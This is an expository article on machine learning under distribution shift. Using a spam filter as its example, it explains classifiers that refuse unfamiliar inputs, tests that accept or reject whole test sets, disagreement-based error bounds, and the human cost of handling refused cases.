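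Suppose the algorithm stopped while $h$ was wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new messages. Both $h$ and $f$ classify every training message correctly, so they agree on those messages but disagree on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new ones. Step 2 would then have found $f$, or a classifier that disagrees with $h$ even more, and the algorithm would have continued.

The algorithm rarely refuses ordinary mail because it never refuses a training message. A limited number of classifiers determines which messages it refuses, so the refused region can't fit the sample too closely, and few new messages from $P$ fall inside it.

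With the best choice of $\varepsilon$ and a class of VC dimension $v$, the algorithm achieves $\mathrm{rej}_P\le\varepsilon^*$ and $\mathrm{err}_Q\le2\varepsilon^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8v\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For linear rules on 20 word counts, a million messages of each kind guarantee, with 95% confidence, at most 4.9% refusals and 9.9% errors. With 10,000 of each, the limits rise to 41% and 83%, which are too high to be useful. When a perfect classifier exists and the distribution doesn't shift, ordinary learning has an error of order $v/n$, which is much smaller than $\sqrt{v/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower $\sqrt{v/n}$ rate is unavoidable for some classes, however many unlabelled messages the learner has.

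The guarantee also holds against a spammer who knows the training mail, $h$ and the algorithm. This spammer can replace any number of messages in an ordinary batch with anything, not just with slightly altered versions as in adversarial training. With high probability, the filter errs on only a small share of the resulting batch, and the unreplaced messages it refuses also make up only a small share of the batch.

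### A filter that counts suspicious words

Suppose each filter in the class marks a message as spam if it contains at least $t$ suspicious words. In the training mail, wanted messages had at most 3 such words and spam had at least 8, so every $t$ from 4 to 8 fits. ERM happens to return $t=6$. A batch of 100 new messages arrives, and the provider sets $\varepsilon$ to 5%.

| Suspicious words | New messages | Label from $t=6$ | Filter that fits the training mail but disagrees | Outcome |
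|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 40 | Wanted | None | Answered |
| 4 or 5 | 12 | Wanted | $t=4$ | Refused in round 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 28 | Spam | $t=8$ | Refused in round 1 |
| 8 or more | 20 | Spam | None | Answered |

If some value of $t$ is right for all mail, all 60 answers are correct. If only 3 messages had contained 4 or 5 suspicious words, the algorithm would have stopped after round 1 and labelled them "wanted", making at most 3 errors. A spammer who noticed this and sent a thousand messages with five suspicious words would gain nothing, because the algorithm would then refuse to label them.

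### The right filter has to be in the class

Rejectron doesn't necessarily refuse to classify unfamiliar mail. Suppose every filter in the class looks for some subset of a list of 20 English words, and the Finnish mail contains none of them. Every filter then labels all the Finnish mail "wanted", so the filters never disagree on it and Rejectron classifies all of it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that some filter in the class labels all mail correctly. Here, that would mean there is no Finnish spam.

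A very rich class has the opposite problem. If a network can fit any labels, then for every message outside the training sample, some setting of its parameters fits the sample and disagrees with $h$ on that message. Rejectron would therefore refuse all new mail outside the sample, including ordinary mail.

The earlier example of twelve points on a line also violates the assumption, since no threshold labels both the training and the test points correctly. The thresholds that fit the training points differ on at most one test point. Rejectron abstains on that one and mislabels the other five. It also can't detect a change in what users want, because the messages look the same as before.

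Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier errs on a share $\eta$ of each distribution, no learner can always keep the combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. Ignoring constants, even an $\eta$ of 1% puts this limit at 10%.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron also needs exact ERM, which can take an infeasible amount of time even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by making a coarser demand. Their learner sees labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, and either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a classifier. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

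- If it accepts, the classifier's test error is at most $\varepsilon$.
- If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The test distribution can be anything, but most of the efficient algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

In general, checking whether two distributions are equal takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. The learner can avoid this by checking only for differences that matter to the classifiers in its class. Suppose the classifiers are linear, with two features and a boundary through the origin, and the training data determine the boundary's angle to within one degree either way. The possible boundaries then disagree only in two thin wedges, which together cover 4 of the 360 degrees, or 1.1% of the inputs if the inputs are spread evenly around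 the origin. The learner rejects if 20% of the test inputs fall in the wedges and accepts if 1% do. When it accepts, its error is at most about 1%, even if the test inputs otherwise look nothing like the training inputs.

For other classes, the learner compares averages of products of features over the training and test inputs, and rejects if any of them differ noticeably. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with its sign. This works if every classifier in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on the training inputs. The squared gap between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the averages the learner compared. If the learner doesn't reject, a gap that is small on the training inputs is therefore small on the test inputs too.

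The table gives running times for $d$ features, leaving out some logarithmic factors.

| Class | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Log-concave (includes normal) | May be noisy | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
| Linear, any boundary | Normal | A classifier in the class is perfect | $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
| Linear, any boundary | Normal, or uniform on $\pm1$ features | May be noisy | $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
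| Intersections of $\ell$ linear classifiers | Normal, or uniform on $\pm1$ features | May be noisy | $d^{O(\ell^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees with $s$ nodes | Uniform on $\pm1$ features | May be noisy | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

The word "efficient" can be misleading. With 20 features, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and constants ignored, the second row gives about 1,000 steps and the third about $10^{130}$. For noisy labels, the error limit also includes a multiple of $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that any one classifier achieves on the two distributions. Klivans and colleagues prove that some such term is unavoidable. They also show that some classes, such as convex sets, are much harder to learn under this model than in ordinary learning.

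### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and their distribution meets a further condition.

The assumptions on training inputs seem hard to avoid. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, for arbitrary training distributions, rejecting whole test sets is computationally no easier than refusing single inputs. Their proof converts a learner that rejects whole test sets into one that refuses single inputs. When the original learner rejects a test set, it has distinguished the test inputs from the training inputs, which gives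 a weak rule for guessing which of the two a single input came from. Repeating the process splits the inputs into regions. The combined learner uses the original learner's classifier in regions the original learner accepts, and refuses in regions where nearly all the inputs come from the test set. The remaining regions contain so few test inputs that any answer is acceptable.

Without assumptions on the training inputs, both tasks are therefore at least as hard for linear classifiers as learning DNF formulas, which are rules such as "(prize and urgent) or (invoice and link)". Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas in general. A learner can avoid this difficulty for linear classifiers if it can request labels for inputs it chooses, before it sees the test set.

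*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster algorithms for refusing single inputs when the training distribution is convenient. For DNF formulas with $s$ terms and uniform training inputs, the exponent of $d$ in the running time falls from about $\sqrt s$ to $\log^2 s$. The paper also bounds the error when labels are noisy. If the best classifier errs on 1% of each distribution, the bound is about 21% when the learner may refuse 10% of ordinary inputs, and about 11% when it may refuse 20%.

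The original definition requires acceptance only when nothing has shifted, so a learner that rejected the mail after every tiny change would satisfy it but be useless to a provider whose mail changes daily. Their method can also serve as a tolerant learner, which must accept whenever the two input distributions are close.

In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) tightens the guarantee for noisy labels. The learner looks for a classifier $h$, possibly randomised, that keeps

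$$s=\sup_{f}\big[Q(h\ne f)-L_P(f)\big]$$

small, where $f$ ranges over the class. Estimating $s$ requires no test labels. If $h^*$ is the classifier with the lowest combined error $\lambda$, then

$$L_Q(h)\le Q(h\ne h^*)+L_Q(h^*)\le s+L_P(h^*)+L_Q(h^*)=s+\lambda .$$

The usual guarantee is $\lambda$ plus the lowest training-distribution error in the class, plus $\varepsilon$. If the distribution doesn't shift and the best classifier errs on 5% of inputs, $\lambda$ is 10%, so the usual guarantee is about 15% and the new one, which still includes $\lambda$, is about 10%.

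*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies the idea behind Rejectron to sequences of decisions. A driving system trained on an expert's demonstrations continues only while a small set of alternative policies, all consistent with those demonstrations, agree on the next action. If the system has learned only on dry roads and meets a blizzard, it should pull over at the first disagreement. The learner needs recordings of the situations the expert met in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there.

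### Estimating the error rate from disagreement

The provider can also use disagreement to estimate how badly the filter might do, instead of refusing messages. Rosenfeld and Garg do this with a critic in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. While Rejectron's proof needs the true labelling to be in the class, their bound assumes only that the critic's disagreement with the filter grows from training to test data by at least as much as the true labelling's does. Nobody can check this assumption without test labels.

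The evidence for such bounds therefore comes from measuring how often they fail. Mishra and Liu tested critics that use the network's internal features as well as critics that use its outputs, again with a permitted failure rate of 1%. The table compares the two kinds of critic for the original method and for Mishra and Liu's method, ODD. The last column shows the average gap between the bound and the true accuracy.

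| Method and critic | Violations, ordinary training | Violations, domain-adversarial training | Average gap, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg, features | 0% | 0% | 28 points |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, outputs | 1.1% | 25% | 15 points |
| ODD, features | 1.1% | 6.7% | 25 points |
| ODD, outputs | 6.6% | 26.7% | 12 points |

The tighter bounds failed more often. When ODD's output-based bound failed, it overstated accuracy by 3 points on average after ordinary training and by 7 after domain-adversarial training. These errors are modest, but a bound that is supposed to fail at most 1% of the time isn't a guarantee if it fails in a quarter of cases. The feature-based bounds failed much less often, though a lower bound 25 points below the true accuracy will often be too low to act on.

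In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in how these methods train the critic. With more than two classes, the surrogate loss can favour agreement where disagreement would give a higher bound. With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and ten classes, this happens for inputs whose training probability is between about 56% and 100% of their test probability. The critic then disagrees too little, so the bound looks tighter than it should.

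Their replacement loss penalises only the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's label. It found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But when they set very low target failure rates, the bounds failed more often than the target with either loss. The bounds still depend on an assumption about the true labelling, which can be wrong however good the critic is.

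Disagreement can also be used to test for a shift. If a critic can disagree with the classifier much more easily on new data than on training data, the shift may be harmful. Marchant and colleagues tested this on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With only 10 new patients, the test ranked a shifted sample above an unshifted one 91% of the time using their loss, compared with 82% using an earlier loss.

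### Who handles the refused cases

A limit on the shift also limits how often the filter refuses to classify a message. If no message is more than ten times as frequent in the new mail as in the old, and the filter refuses 1% of the old mail, it refuses at most 10% of the new. This bound covers the provider whose business mail rises from 5% to 50%, a tenfold increase. If the new mail doesn't overlap with the old, the filter may refuse all of it.

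Refusing even 10% of inputs can create a lot of work. If 100,000 messages arrive each day and a person needs 30 seconds to sort one, the refused mail takes about 83 hours of work a day. A spammer who can't get messages past the filter could still overwhelm the people who check refusals. In a hospital, refused scans go back to a radiologist, which works only if the hospital has kept enough radiologists.

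Refusals can also fall mostly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial systems that guessed gender from photographs and were very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. Refusing to classify the dark-skinned faces would prevent errors but deny those people the service. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning at all.

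Sorting the refused cases does, however, produce labels. Once people have sorted a few thousand Finnish messages, the provider can retrain the filter on the labelled examples that its training sample lacked.
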